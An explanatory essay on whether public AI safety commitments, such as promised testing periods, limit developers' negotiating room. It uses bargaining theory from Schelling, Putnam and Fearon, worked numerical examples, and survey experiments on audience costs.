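# Do public safety commitments limit AI developers' room to negotiate?

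## Public commitments, audiences and room to negotiate

A public safety commitment is a published statement by a company or government that it will, or will not, do something for the sake of AI safety. A developer may promise to test every model before release, to refuse certain uses, or to stop training if a model shows a dangerous ability. A government may pledge to inspect models or to keep AI out of certain military decisions. These companies and governments also negotiate with customers, regulators, rivals and one another, and the other side has usually read their commitments. This can help them, because the other side sees that they cannot easily give way, but it can also prevent them from accepting a deal they would otherwise want.

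An invented case shows how one announcement can do either. A developer promises eight weeks of safety testing before each release. A customer then offers a contract worth $10 million to the developer if the next model arrives in five weeks. The developer's managers estimate that rushing would cost $2 million in overtime and later repairs. If they had promised nothing, they would take the offer and gain $8 million, and the customer, knowing this, would have little reason to wait.

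Suppose the developer has made the promise, and breaking it would lose the developer a further $12 million as engineers resign and other customers cancel. The five-week contract would then leave the developer $4 million worse off than no contract, so it refuses. If the customer can wait, it will probably settle for eight weeks, and the developer gets the whole $10 million. If the customer can't wait, it buys elsewhere, and the developer loses a contract it would have signed without the promise. If breaking the promise would cost only $3 million, the five-week contract would still leave the developer $5 million better off, so it signs.

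The engineers and the other customers are an *audience*, meaning anyone who hears a commitment and can penalise a party for breaking it. The $12 million is an *audience cost*, the penalty a party suffers from its audience for going back on a public commitment, apart from the direct effects of the change. The $2 million for rushing is a direct effect, so it doesn't count. *Negotiating flexibility* is the range of deals a party can accept without an audience cost. Here that range is any contract that leaves room for eight weeks of testing. The announcement removes all other deals from the range, whether the penalty is $3 million or $12 million, but the size of the penalty determines whether the developer later accepts one of them anyway.

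Losing a contract because of a promise does not always mean the promise was faulty. Testing may need eight weeks to find a dangerous flaw, in which case the promise exists to prevent deals like the five-week one. The harder cases are deals that a careful person would approve but the published wording rules out, such as seven weeks of testing with extra tests by an outside laboratory.

### Where the idea comes from

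The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of commitment in bargaining. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The essay became the second chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, which Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, credits with a fundamental influence on game theory. Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of game theory's founding book.

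His example is a man buying a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows this, and the buyer would like to pay $16,000. Announcing that he won't go higher proves nothing, but he could make an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The bet really does lower his limit to $16,000, because any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. The seller can then take $16,000 or lose the sale.

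Schelling saw that the seller can get around the bet by threatening to sell at $16,000 anyway, which would leave the holder of the bet with nothing, and offering the holder a small sum to release the buyer. If the buyer had bet with many people, paying them all would be too expensive. A public promise offers some of the same protection. If a developer has made its promise to thousands of employees, customers and readers, there is no single person the other side can pay to release the developer.

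Publicity can therefore bind a negotiator as the bet does. Union negotiators who want $2 an hour and expect an offer of $1.60 may persuade their members that only incompetents would come back with much less than $2. They then could not accept a low offer even if they wanted to. Schelling observed that national representatives often make statements before a conference to arouse a public opinion that "permits no concessions to be made". This works only if outsiders can see both the opening position and the final outcome. A developer that promises eight weeks of testing cannot credibly cite that promise as a reason to refuse concessions if nobody outside the company can find out how long the testing lasted.

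He also warned that both sides may use the tactic, and neither can be sure how firmly the other has committed itself. Two people who bargain by letter may each sign a final offer before the other's arrives, and no sale follows. A negotiator who wants to back down needs an excuse, preferably a new reading of the old promise that even the opponent finds persuasive. The developer in the invented case might announce that two teams working side by side for four weeks amount to eight weeks of testing, though its engineers might not accept that.

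In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) pictured a national leader negotiating at two tables at once, with foreign counterparts at one and legislators, parties and interest groups at the other. He called the set of agreements that people at home would approve the leader's "win-set". A small win-set is an advantage because the leader can plausibly say that a worse deal would never pass. During the Panama Canal talks, the American secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that the treaty had to satisfy at least 67 senators. But an agreement has to lie inside both sides' win-sets, and the smaller they are, the less likely they are to overlap. Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements before the Falklands war, but one government or the other rejected each of them.

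Approval in this sense does not have to be a vote. Putnam gives the example of a debtor government that agrees an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund, but whose labour unions then withhold the cooperation it needs. He called this kind of failure *involuntary defection*, in which the negotiator means to keep the bargain but cannot. An AI executive is in much the same position if the company's engineers refuse to carry out a contract the executive has signed.

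Putnam also describes a public pledge that widened a leader's options at home. At the Bonn summit of 1978, President Carter promised to lift controls on American oil prices, which his closest political aides opposed. Germany and Japan carried out their side of the bargain more than six months before he acted, so he could have backed out. He kept his promise, which Putnam attributes to the political and diplomatic damage that reneging would have done. The pledge strengthened officials who already wanted the policy. A safety team inside a company might welcome a public promise for the same reason, since the team could cite it in disputes with the sales department.

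James Fearon, also a political scientist, put the penalty into a formal model of crises between states in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994). Two leaders choose at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate, and a leader who backs down incurs audience costs that grow as the public confrontation goes on. By staying in, each side gradually reveals how much it cares. In the model, once a crisis has begun, who backs down depends on relative audience costs and not directly on observable military strength. The side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, and Fearon expected democracies to have stronger domestic audiences than other states.

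Fearon's model fits some AI disputes better than others. A safety promise may sit on a company's website for a year without any confrontation, and Fearon's argument does not imply that dropping it becomes more damaging over that time. The model fits better once a dispute is public and both sides are restating their positions to the press.

### Tying hands and paying up front

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a party can show that it means what it says. It can *tie its hands* by creating a penalty that it will suffer later if it fails to follow through, or *sink costs* by spending money now, as a state does when it mobilises troops. After 1945, the United States had to persuade others that it would go to war for distant interests. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, presents Schelling's idea of tying hands as the conceptual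 solution to this problem in the 1950s.

A $5 million testing laboratory is a sunk cost for a developer. It suggests that the managers care about testing, since managers who didn't would be unlikely to spend the money. But the money is gone whichever contract they sign, so it adds no penalty to the five-week offer. The promise of eight weeks ties the developer's hands, because it takes almost no money to publish but brings a penalty if broken. Many real steps do some of both. Closing the laboratory a year later, for example, would embarrass the company. Only the tied hands reduce the developer's room to negotiate, and only if somebody is able and willing to impose the penalty.

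### Who can punish an AI developer

| Audience | How it can punish | What may hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Resign, refuse work, sign open letters, talk to journalists | Pay and shares; confidentiality terms |
| Customers | Cancel, decline to renew, buy from a rival | The trouble of switching; a wish for the product sooner |
| Investors | Sell, withhold new money, vote against directors | They may profit from the breach |
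| Regulators and legislators | Open inquiries, pursue misleading statements, write stricter rules | They need legal powers and proof |
| Campaign groups | Publicise the breach, organise boycotts, file complaints | They have little direct hold on revenue |
| Voters | Press elected officials to act | Other issues matter more to them |

Journalists inform all of these groups, since few outsiders would otherwise hear of a breach. A government that makes a safety commitment answers to a different mix of groups, mainly voters and legislators but also allied governments.

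The size of an audience cost depends on more than the number of listeners. *Autocratic Audience Costs* sets out three conditions for governments that also apply well to companies. Members of the audience must be able and willing to act together, they must disapprove of backing down, and the other side in the negotiation must be able to see that punishment is possible.

Staff do well on the first condition because they know one another, and some of them know which tests actually ran. Customers are scattered, and the one who asked for the model in five weeks is unlikely to complain about getting it. Investors may value the new contract and overlook the promise. To see why visibility matters, suppose that the developer's engineers are ready to walk out but have said so only in private messages to their managers. The managers still refuse to sign, but the customer doesn't know why, mistakes the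 refusal for ordinary haggling, and keeps insisting on delivery in five weeks. The developer is then constrained without gaining *bargaining leverage*, the better terms that a party obtains because the other side knows that party cannot easily accept worse ones.

### Four negotiations

The clearest case is a sale to a government, where a ministry or an army wants a use or a delivery date that the developer has publicly ruled out. A company with many other customers can answer that if it did this for one buyer, it would have to do it for everyone, a defence Schelling called universally exploited. But a government has leverage that a private buyer lacks, such as its other contracts with the company or the threat of new rules. Schelling pointed out that such a threat has force only if the party making it can connect it to the matter under discussion, so both sides have reason to contest what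 is on the agenda.

Developers also negotiate with regulators over what a rule will require and how to check compliance. Because the two sides will negotiate again, a company that concedes one point changes what the regulator expects of it on the next. Its published promises may weaken its position, since a regulator can reasonably ask why it objects to a legal duty to do what it already claims to do.

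Rival developers usually negotiate over whether all of them will adopt the same testing rule or the same pace. A company may offer a *reciprocal commitment*, a promise to act if named others do too. Such deals often burden one party more than another, and the others could naturally make up for this by paying it. Schelling, following the economist William Fellner, noted that firms may have to accept a worse joint result where a payment between them would be evidence of illegal collusion. Competing AI companies would have the same reason to be wary of paying one another to slow down.

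The fourth negotiation is between governments, so Putnam's two-table model applies in its original form. The governments may differ a good deal in how far they can bind themselves. Schelling thought that democratic and totalitarian governments might differ in their ability to let public opinion bind them, but he left open which kind of government the difference would favour.

### What an audience cost is not

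When a company keeps an inconvenient promise, people readily conclude that it did so out of fear of its audience. In principle, one could test this by comparing two companies that take the same action in the same circumstances, where only one had promised not to. The audience cost is any additional penalty that falls on the company that made the promise.

A refusal based on conviction does not show that a public promise has limited the developer's room to negotiate. If the developer's managers believe that five weeks of testing is reckless, they will refuse the contract with or without a published promise. The customer sees the same refusal whether the managers act from conviction or from fear of how their audience will react, but the difference may show later if good evidence emerges that five weeks is enough. Managers who acted from conviction will then change their minds, while those who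 fear their audience may believe the evidence and still refuse.

A legal duty can also resemble an audience cost. If a statute requires eight weeks of testing, every developer that runs a shorter test faces the fine, including those that said nothing about testing. But when a regulator penalises a company because its public statement misled people, the penalty is part of the audience cost, since a company that had stayed silent would escape it.

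The direct loss from the new policy is the loss most easily confused with the penalty for breaking a promise. If the developer ships after five weeks and the model exposes customers' records, the customers who leave would also have left a company that had made no promise. Some of them will be angry about the records and some about the broken promise, and many could not say which matters more. According to Crisman-Cox's *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, scholars of international relations still disagree about whether audiences punish leaders for backing down at all, and about what method could settle the question. Survey experiments can hold the policy fixed and vary only the promise, but nobody can observe how a real company would have fared without its announcement. The record of real breaches is also biased, because companies that expect a heavy penalty will mostly keep their promises.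 The breaches that outsiders can study will therefore tend to be those for which the company expected a light penalty.

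## How a public commitment changes the terms of a deal

Schelling's house buyer faced a seller who had made no bet of his own, but a developer may face a customer, regulator or rival that can also make public announcements. Leventoğlu and Tarar (2005), in *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining*, built a mathematical model in which each side may speak to its audience before the talks begin. The model gives exact figures for what each side demands and how well it does.

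### Dividing a pie

Two sides have a pie of size 1 to divide. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or makes its own proposal in the next round. They alternate until one accepts. A slice is worth less to them the longer they wait for it, and the *discount factor*, δ, is the fraction of its value that remains after a one-round delay. If δ is 0.9, a slice received next round is worth nine tenths of the same slice now.

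If neither side has announced a commitment, the side that proposes first offers the other just enough that refusing would gain it nothing. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* credits this result to Rubinstein (1982). With a discount factor δ of 0.9, the proposer keeps about 0.526 and offers 0.474. The other side could refuse and take 0.526 in the next round, but after discounting that is worth only 0.474 now. If a coin toss decides who proposes first, each side expects 0.50.

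In Leventoğlu and Tarar's model, each side begins by announcing a minimum share. A side that later accepts less incurs a penalty equal to φ times the shortfall, where φ measures how severe its audience is. If φ is 1, a side that demanded 0.60 and settles for 0.55 incurs a penalty of 0.05, in addition to getting a smaller share. If φ is 0, there is no penalty.

In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its own announcement, side 1 demands

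(1 + φ₁) / (1 + δ + φ₁ + φ₂)

and side 2 demands the same with the two φs swapped. Side 1's own penalty rate appears above and below the line, so a more severe audience pushes its demand up towards the whole pie. Its opponent's rate appears only below the line and pulls the demand down. If both rates are zero, the formula gives 1/(1 + δ), which is the 0.526 that a proposer gets anyway. The demand is also less of a wild opening bid than one might expect. It is exactly the share that side 1 will get if it proposes first, and it will fall short only if the other side does.

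Suppose a developer with an attentive public (φ₁ = 1) is negotiating with a customer whose public takes no interest (φ₂ = 0). The developer demands 2/2.9, or about 0.69. If the developer proposes first, it takes 0.69 and the customer accepts the rest. If the customer proposes first, it has to make an offer the developer won't refuse. By refusing, the developer could get 0.69 in the next round, which is worth 0.62 now. But an offer of 0.62 is no longer enough, because the developer would also incur a penalty for falling 0.07 short of its demand. The customer has to offer about 0.655, at which point the developer's share minus its penalty is worth 0.62.

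On average, the developer's share rises from 0.50 to about 0.67, and the customer's falls to 0.33. The developer incurs a small penalty whenever the customer goes first, which reduces its average payoff to about 0.655. The developer therefore gains by making one kind of deal worse for itself, while the customer bears most of the burden of avoiding that outcome.

### When both sides have an audience

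If φ is 1 on both sides, each demands 2/3.9, or about 0.513. The two demands add up to more than the pie, so one side must disappoint its audience. Whoever proposes first takes 0.513 and leaves 0.487, and the other side incurs a penalty of about 0.026 for the shortfall. Before the coin toss, each side expects about 0.487 instead of 0.50. The pie is divided as evenly as it would be without announcements, and the penalty is a pure loss.

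The table works the formula through for four pairs of audiences, with δ at 0.9 and an even chance of proposing first.

| φ₁ | φ₂ | Average share, side 1 | Average share, side 2 | Payoff after penalties, side 1 | Payoff after penalties, side 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.672 | 0.328 | 0.655 | 0.328 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.487 | 0.487 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.602 | 0.398 | 0.582 | 0.388 |

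In the third row, each side has a reason to announce a demand if the other does. If side 2 has demanded 0.513 and side 1 keeps quiet, side 1 can expect only about 0.469. It does better to make a demand of its own, and the same reasoning applies to side 2. Leventoğlu and Tarar recognised this as a prisoner's dilemma, the standard case in game theory where each party's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had both held back.

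Side 1 gets more than the 0.50 it would have had without announcements only if φ₁ is greater than φ₂/δ. If δ is 0.9 and φ₂ is 1, φ₁ has to be above about 1.11. A somewhat stronger audience than side 2's is therefore enough for side 1 to gain from announcements, and the range in which both sides lose is narrow.

This condition also determines who will want to negotiate in secret. Two sides with similar audiences would both gain by agreeing to say nothing in public until they had a deal, which Leventoğlu and Tarar offered as a rationale for secret talks. But in the fourth row of the table, side 1 gains from publicity and has no reason to agree to secrecy. So a developer with an outspoken workforce might refuse a confidential negotiation, while a customer with no comparable audience would press for one.

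The size of the loss depends on how much delay reduces the deal's value. If δ is 0.99, another round reduces it very little, and when φ is 1 for both sides, each expects about 0.499 and so loses almost nothing. If δ is 0.5, each expects only 0.43. A developer selling a model that will soon be out of date may be closer to the second case, and an exchange of public demands could then cause a substantial loss for both it and its customer.

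The bargaining model includes only what the two negotiators get, which is a complication when they are bargaining over something like testing time. People whose records a faulty AI model might expose have no part in the talks. They may be better off if the developer has bound itself with a public promise, even though the two negotiators together lose a little. Secret talks would remove the audience whose reaction deters the developer from breaking that promise. The case for secrecy is therefore stronger for the price of a contract than for the length of the tests.

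### How talks fail altogether

In the 2005 model, the second side always accepts the first proposal. Announcements can change the split and waste part of the pie, but they never prevent a deal. The model therefore needs at least one more feature to explain an *impasse*, a negotiation that ends without agreement although some deal would have left both sides better off.

One such factor is the ability to walk away. *Public commitment in crisis bargaining* (Tarar and Leventoǧlu, 2009) models two states that know everything about each other and can go to war instead of settling. Public commitments still produce bargaining leverage, but when both states make them, war becomes a possible equilibrium.

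Suppose a developer and a customer could each get the equivalent of 0.40 of the pie by dealing with somebody else. Any split that gives each of them between 0.40 and 0.60 is better than walking away. Now suppose φ is 1 and the developer announces that it won't accept less than 0.80. If it took 0.60, it would incur a penalty of 0.20 and be left with 0.40, which is no better than dealing elsewhere. Walking away brings no penalty because it doesn't break the promise. The announcement therefore raises the lowest share the developer will actually accept from 0.40 to 0.60.

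If the customer has announced nothing, it can give the developer 0.60 and keep 0.40. But if the customer has made the same announcement, their demands total 1.20 when there is only 1 to divide, and there is no deal. Neither side would gain by softening its position alone. If the developer withdrew its demand, the customer would still insist on 0.60, and the developer would get the 0.40 it could have had elsewhere. More moderate demands can also be an equilibrium, so impasse is possible but not certain.

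Nobody in that story is mistaken about anything, but much of the literature on impasse concerns negotiators who don't know how firmly they or their opponents are committed, which was Schelling's own worry. *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford 1982) gave the first formal treatment of this problem. In its model, two negotiators state their demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each learns how much it would lose by backing down, but not how much the other would lose, and then chooses whether to hold firm or concede.

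In a simple example, two negotiators are dividing a pie. Each has a 30% chance of being stuck with its demand because backing down would be worse than losing the whole pie. Otherwise, it loses nothing by backing down and does so when necessary. If both ask for half, each gets 0.50. If only one asks for nearly everything, there is a 21% chance that it is stuck and the other is free, in which case it gets nearly the whole pie. There is a 70% chance that it is free and falls back on half. Its expected share is about 0.56, so it does better than by asking for half. If both ask for nearly everything, they compromise at half each when both are free, but there is a 9% chance that both are stuck and get nothing. Each then expects about 0.455, less than if both had asked for half.

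If the chance of being stuck were 60%, the same gamble would be worth only about 0.44, because the opponent would so often be stuck too. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, proved a similar general result in a model very close to Crawford's. If the chance of a prohibitive penalty is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement. If it is above one half, agreement may be certain, but in at least one equilibrium talks still fail whenever both sides are stuck.

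A promise that probably won't bind can therefore still be dangerous in a negotiation. If a developer's managers think their engineers will most likely let a breach pass, they may be more inclined to make a bold announcement because they expect to be able to back down later, but occasionally they will be unable to.

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, obtained a harsher result by assuming that commitments can fail. In their model, each side can try to commit itself at a small cost, and each attempt holds with a fixed probability. If attempts always held, one side could claim everything and the other would gain nothing by paying to make a competing claim. When attempts can fail, a competing claim becomes worthwhile. If the probability of holding is 0.8, a side that makes no commitment while the other claims everything gets a share only when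 that claim fails, so it can expect about 0.10 of the total. If it also claims everything, it can expect about 0.18. Both sides therefore claim everything, and in 64% of cases both commitments hold and there is no deal.

Dutta attributed the difference between these results to an assumption about why negotiators stand firm. Ellingsen and Miettinen assume that a commitment is equally likely to hold however much it demands. If negotiators instead choose whether to back down, a bigger demand makes giving way more painful for the opponent, who becomes more likely to stand firm. Suppose a customer has promised its users a launch in six weeks. If the developer insists on seven weeks, the customer has to break its promise only slightly, but its managers might lose their jobs if they agree to twelve. The developer therefore has a reason to moderate its demand.

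In Dutta's version, penalties can take any size, and both sides have a nearly exact estimate of them before deciding whether to concede. Disagreement then disappears if both sides face the same uncertain penalty, or if their penalties are independent and large ones are likely enough. He illustrates this with Anna Hazare's campaign in India for an anti-corruption law. When Hazare and the government made incompatible demands, nobody knew which of them the public would support. Rallies and opinion polls soon showed that Hazare would lose a huge following if he retreated, while the government had less to lose, and the government backed down.

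An open letter from an AI developer's engineers would have a similar effect, because a customer could see roughly how damaging a breach would be before deciding whether to give way. If the engineers complain only in private, the customer has to decide without that information, as Crawford's negotiators do.

A bolder announcement may not solve this problem for a developer, although Fearon's account of tied hands suggests it would. In Tarar and Leventoğlu's model (*Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises*, 2008), if the object of the talks can be divided, any announcement that wins a better offer is also worth copying for a party that cares little about the issue. A resolute party can distinguish itself only by demanding so much that an irresolute one wouldn't want to do the same. The other side then learns that the party is resolute, but the demand is too high to leave any deal it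 would accept, so the two sides go to war.

They also found a more useful role for a moderate commitment. Suppose a customer makes a developer a single offer. The developer has either a weak alternative, worth 0.30, or a strong one, worth 0.50, and the customer puts the chance of the strong one at 40%. If the talks fail, the customer gets 0.30. The customer could offer 0.50, which the developer will accept in either case, and keep 0.50. Or it could offer 0.30, which the developer will accept only if its alternative is weak. The lower offer is worth 0.54 to the customer on average, so the customer makes that offer, and the talks fail four times in ten.

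Now suppose the developer announces a minimum of 0.45 whichever alternative it has, with φ equal to 2. A developer with a strong alternative already wanted 0.50, so nothing changes for it. A developer with a weak alternative now needs 0.40, because accepting less would hurt it too much with its audience. The average value of the hopeful offer to the customer falls to 0.48, so the customer offers 0.50 and always gets a deal. The customer learns nothing about the developer's real position from the announcement, which prevents the impasse only by making a low offer less attractive.

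If commitments last, a negotiation may fail by dragging on. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) let commitments wear off at random and allowed negotiators who had become free to commit themselves again. This leads to a war of attrition, in which each side holds out in the hope that the other's commitment will lapse first. A developer and a customer arguing about three weeks of testing could use up the three weeks in a standoff.

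A promise that almost never binds has little effect on the terms of a deal. Tatur showed in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* that as both sides' power to commit falls towards zero, the outcome approaches the split that standard bargaining theory predicts without commitments. A developer in that position gains little leverage from its announcement and faces little risk of an impasse.

*Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* compares groups that need everyone's consent with groups that decide by majority. Under unanimity, there is always an equilibrium in which some of the gains are lost, and efficient equilibria exist only if the group is small enough and commitments are likely enough to bind. Under any majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient. This is probably because a majority can leave out a member who demands too much, so committing to a large demand may get that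 member excluded instead of winning it a larger share. Developers that want a *joint arrangement*, an agreement to follow the same safety rule or pace, might take this as an argument against giving each company a veto. But leaving out a leading developer could defeat the purpose of the arrangement, and the model doesn't address this because it is about dividing gains.

### What people do in the laboratory

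These models assume negotiators who calculate well and care only about their own payoff. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), people dividing 12 euros under similar rules behaved much less selfishly than the theory predicts. One player proposed a split and the other accepted or refused. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first announce a binding minimum. A selfish responder should have demanded 10 euros, because the proposer would get 2 euros either way. Responders asked for about half of the 12 euros or slightly more.

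In another version, both players committed at the same time, the arrangement that most worried Schelling. Each demanded about half, and in the later rounds almost every pair reached a deal. Without commitments, players kept losing money to refusals even in the late rounds. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain this pattern.

The result counts against the idea that binding commitments on both sides usually lead to impasse, but it is partly due to the even split of 12 euros, which everyone can see and most people consider fair. A developer that has promised eight weeks and a customer that wants five have no such obvious compromise. Six and a half weeks might not seem fair or safe to anyone. The players also had no employees or voters who might have wanted them to ask for more.

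The players in that experiment could not choose how firm their commitments were. Chlaß and Miettinen also describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024), in which responders chose both a minimum and the cost of backing down from it. Proposers conceded more when that cost was high enough to make the minimum credible, as Schelling would have expected. Yet responders commonly chose a cost too low to hold them to their minimum. Knowing whether the proposer had committed did not change their behaviour either, so they seem not to have thought much about the danger of an impasse.

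### Red lines that cannot be split

Many safety promises don't fit the pie model, in which a small concession brings a small penalty. A *red line* is a term that a party says it will not accept whatever it is offered in return, and the party's audience may react as strongly to a small breach as to a large one.

The invented developer from the previous section would lose $12 million by breaking its eight-week promise for a five-week contract. Suppose the customer now offers the same $10 million for a compromise of seven weeks, and that hurrying by one week costs only $500,000. If the audience's penalty is proportional, at $4 million for each missing week, the developer still gains $5.5 million and signs. If the penalty is the full $12 million for any breach, the developer would lose $2.5 million, so it refuses. The customer could then persuade it to sign by paying another $3 million. But if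 the developer really does treat its promise as a red line, it will refuse any amount.

Some safety questions are harder to divide than the length of a test. For example, either a person approves each use of a system or the system can act without approval. Even then, negotiators can often divide something else, such as the number of users, the length of a trial or the definition of approval. Tarar and Leventoǧlu suggested that claiming an issue cannot be divided may be just a tactic for extracting large concessions. Compromise remains possible in their model despite such claims.

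A customer that has seen other "final" positions soften will find it hard to tell whether a developer's red line is real, and will reasonably test it. If the line is real, the testing may use up the time in which a different deal was available. A developer can reduce this risk by publishing what its red line leaves open. A promise that "no model will go to customers before an outside laboratory has examined it" still allows bargaining over price, delivery and which laboratory to use. If the developer only says "We will never compromise on safety", the customer can't tell where the line is.

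A refusal at a red line is an impasse if the developer's managers would have liked the seven-week contract on its merits and turned it down only because of what their audience would do. If the managers would have refused out of conviction anyway, and the customer cannot wait, there may be no deal that would leave both of them better off, in which case the refusal is not an impasse.

### Which deals a safety promise blocks

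Each negotiator in the models promises to get a larger share of the pie, because a larger share is always better for the side that gets it. Safety commitments, however, can favour either more caution or less. A company may promise to test for at least eight weeks, or promise its investors that it will never let anything slow it down. Both promises reduce its room to negotiate, but the first penalises deals that allow shorter testing, while the second penalises deals that cause delay.

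Suppose the audience in each case charges the developer $4 million for every week by which it breaks its word. The first deal, the five-week contract, brings in $8 million before any penalty. In the second, the developer and its main rival both agree to test for ten weeks. The two extra weeks would cost the developer $6 million in delayed sales, but the benefits come to $9 million because its rival waits too and both expect fewer expensive failures. The table gives the developer's net result from each deal, in millions of dollars.

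| Deal | No public promise | "At least eight weeks of testing" | "Never more than eight weeks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-week contract | +8 | −4 | +8 |
| Ten-week joint arrangement | +3 | +3 | −5 |

The developer that promised a safety minimum turns down the hurried contract and can still join its rival in a joint slowdown. The one that promised never to slow down signs the contract and rejects the joint slowdown, although it would have gained from joining if it had made no public promise. A large audience cost can therefore protect safety at one company and obstruct it at another. When a negotiator says that a public promise has "tied our hands", one needs to know which actions the promise rules out.

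A public commitment gives a developer leverage only against demands that would break it. The eight-week minimum helps against customers who want the model sooner, but not against a regulator who wants twelve weeks, because testing longer breaks no promise. A vow never to slow down gives the developer an argument against the regulator, because its investors would punish it for giving in. If two rivals that have both made this vow meet to discuss restraint, they are in the same position as the two sides that together needed 1.20 of the pie. Each might prefer a joint arrangement to a race, yet find that the penalty from its investors would be larger than the gain.

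A developer that promises a minimum testing period can also extend its tests without breaking its word, for example if its engineers discover in the seventh week that a dangerous ability takes twelve weeks to find. But it faces a penalty for shortening them, even if the engineers discover that five weeks would have been enough. Most people probably want this asymmetry in a safety promise, since stopping tests too early may do irreversible harm. The restriction is still a disadvantage for the developer, and it grows as testing methods improve and the promised number of weeks becomes a poorer measure of safety.

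Companies with different public commitments can join the same deal if it sets a minimum standard. Suppose a developer has publicly promised to test its models for eight weeks, while its rival currently tests for two and will agree to six but no more. A deal that fixed testing at six weeks for both companies would force the developer to break its promise. If the deal sets six weeks as a minimum, the developer can sign it and still test for eight, and the rival's models get four more weeks of testing than they do now.

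A developer may have promised one group a minimum testing time and another a release schedule that limits it. Suppose it has told its staff that every model will get at least eight weeks of testing, and has told investors to expect a new model every 26 weeks. If building a model takes 18 weeks, exactly eight remain for testing. Agreeing to a customer's request for seven weeks would break the promise to staff, and agreeing to a regulator's request for nine would miss the schedule given to investors. Each promise may have seemed modest when the company made it, but together they leave it no room to negotiate testing time.

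Changing a few words in a public commitment can sometimes restore a developer's room to negotiate. A developer that says it will not slow down "unless our main rivals do the same" has committed to wait if they do. Its investors would still have grounds to complain if it waited alone, but not if it joined the ten-week arrangement.

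## Do voters punish leaders who back down?

In the bargaining models, the severity of each audience is an assumption, so the models can't show how severely real audiences react. Political scientists have tried to measure the penalty, mostly by asking members of the public to judge an imaginary president who goes back on a public statement.

Researchers study this question with survey experiments. They write several versions of a short story that differ in one detail, give each respondent one version at random, and compare the answers. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than sampling error must come from that detail.

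### Threats and promises to stay out

Michael Tomz's *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007) provided the model for later experiments. Respondents read that a foreign country had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the American president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In the other, the president threatened to use force but did nothing when the invasion continued. The United States sent no troops in either version, so any difference in approval must come from the threat. Making the empty threat lowered the president's approval by 16 percentage points. When respondents explained their disapproval, 72% objected that the president had said one thing and done another. Excluding those who thought the president incompetent for misreading the situation, the figure was 61%.

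A threat to send troops differs from a safety promise, which often commits a company *not* to do something. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) also tested broken promises not to send troops. In the summer of 2014, they recruited 2,226 people through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon service that pays people for small online tasks, and randomly assigned them to six groups of about 370. The table shows what each group read and how many strongly or somewhat approved of how the president handled the crisis.

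| What the president said | What the president did | Reason given for the change | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We will stay out" | Stayed out | No change | 51% |
| "We will send forces if the attack continues" | Stayed out | None | 29% |
| "We will send forces if the attack continues" | Stayed out | New information | 65% |
| "We will send forces if the attack continues" | Sent forces | No change | 53% |
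| "We will stay out" | Sent forces | None | 41% |
| "We will stay out" | Sent forces | New information | 51% |

The president lost 22 points for backing out of the threat without a reason, compared with staying out as promised. The president lost 12 points for "backing in", which means sending forces after promising not to, compared with carrying out a threat. Both penalties are clearly different from zero, and chance would not easily produce a gap this large between them.

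A developer can break a safety promise in either way. It backs in if it supplies a model for a use it had ruled out, and backs out if it carries on training after a model shows a dangerous ability that it had said would make it halt. Levy and colleagues suggested that the wording may explain why respondents judged backing out more harshly. When making the threat, the president named the event that would trigger action, so anyone could see when he had failed to act. Many respondents may have taken "we will stay out" to mean "for now", in which case sending troops later was hardly a breach. The experiment did not vary the wording, so this remains a guess. If it is right, breaking a promise with an explicit trigger will bring a heavier penalty than breaking a general assurance.

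The comparison also lacks a president who says nothing at the start. This matters for measuring audience costs because respondents may reward the president who promised to stay out and did so. A company considering a promise needs to know how it would compare with a company that had said nothing, and Levy and colleagues acknowledged that a silent president might have drawn a different reaction.

### Do the results hold up?

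The penalty for breaking a promise of restraint did not replicate in a later study. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, repeated the experiment in July and August 2021 and again found a penalty for backing out of a threat. But respondents were no less supportive of a president who intervened after promising not to than of one who had acted consistently. One failed replication doesn't cancel the original result, and the penalty may depend on the period or the crisis. Still, the evidence is weakest for the kind of promise an AI developer makes when it rules out a use of its models.

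There is much more evidence on empty threats. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments* (2025) repeated four well-known international relations studies in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. In the study on audience costs, 14,183 respondents rated an imaginary leader on a seven-point scale. A leader who made an empty threat scored 0.66 points lower than one who had made no threat, which is roughly a third of the ratings' standard deviation of about 1.9 points. The penalty appeared in all seven countries, ranging from 0.29 points in India to 0.91 in Germany.

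The original American study found a penalty of 1.36 points with 451 respondents, while the new American sample of 2,012 gave 0.64. Sampling error can't easily explain the difference. The new version left out the president's party, which may have changed how people reacted, and striking results from small samples often shrink when a study is repeated. The smaller figure is therefore the better single estimate of how much people mind an empty threat.

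### What the audience objects to

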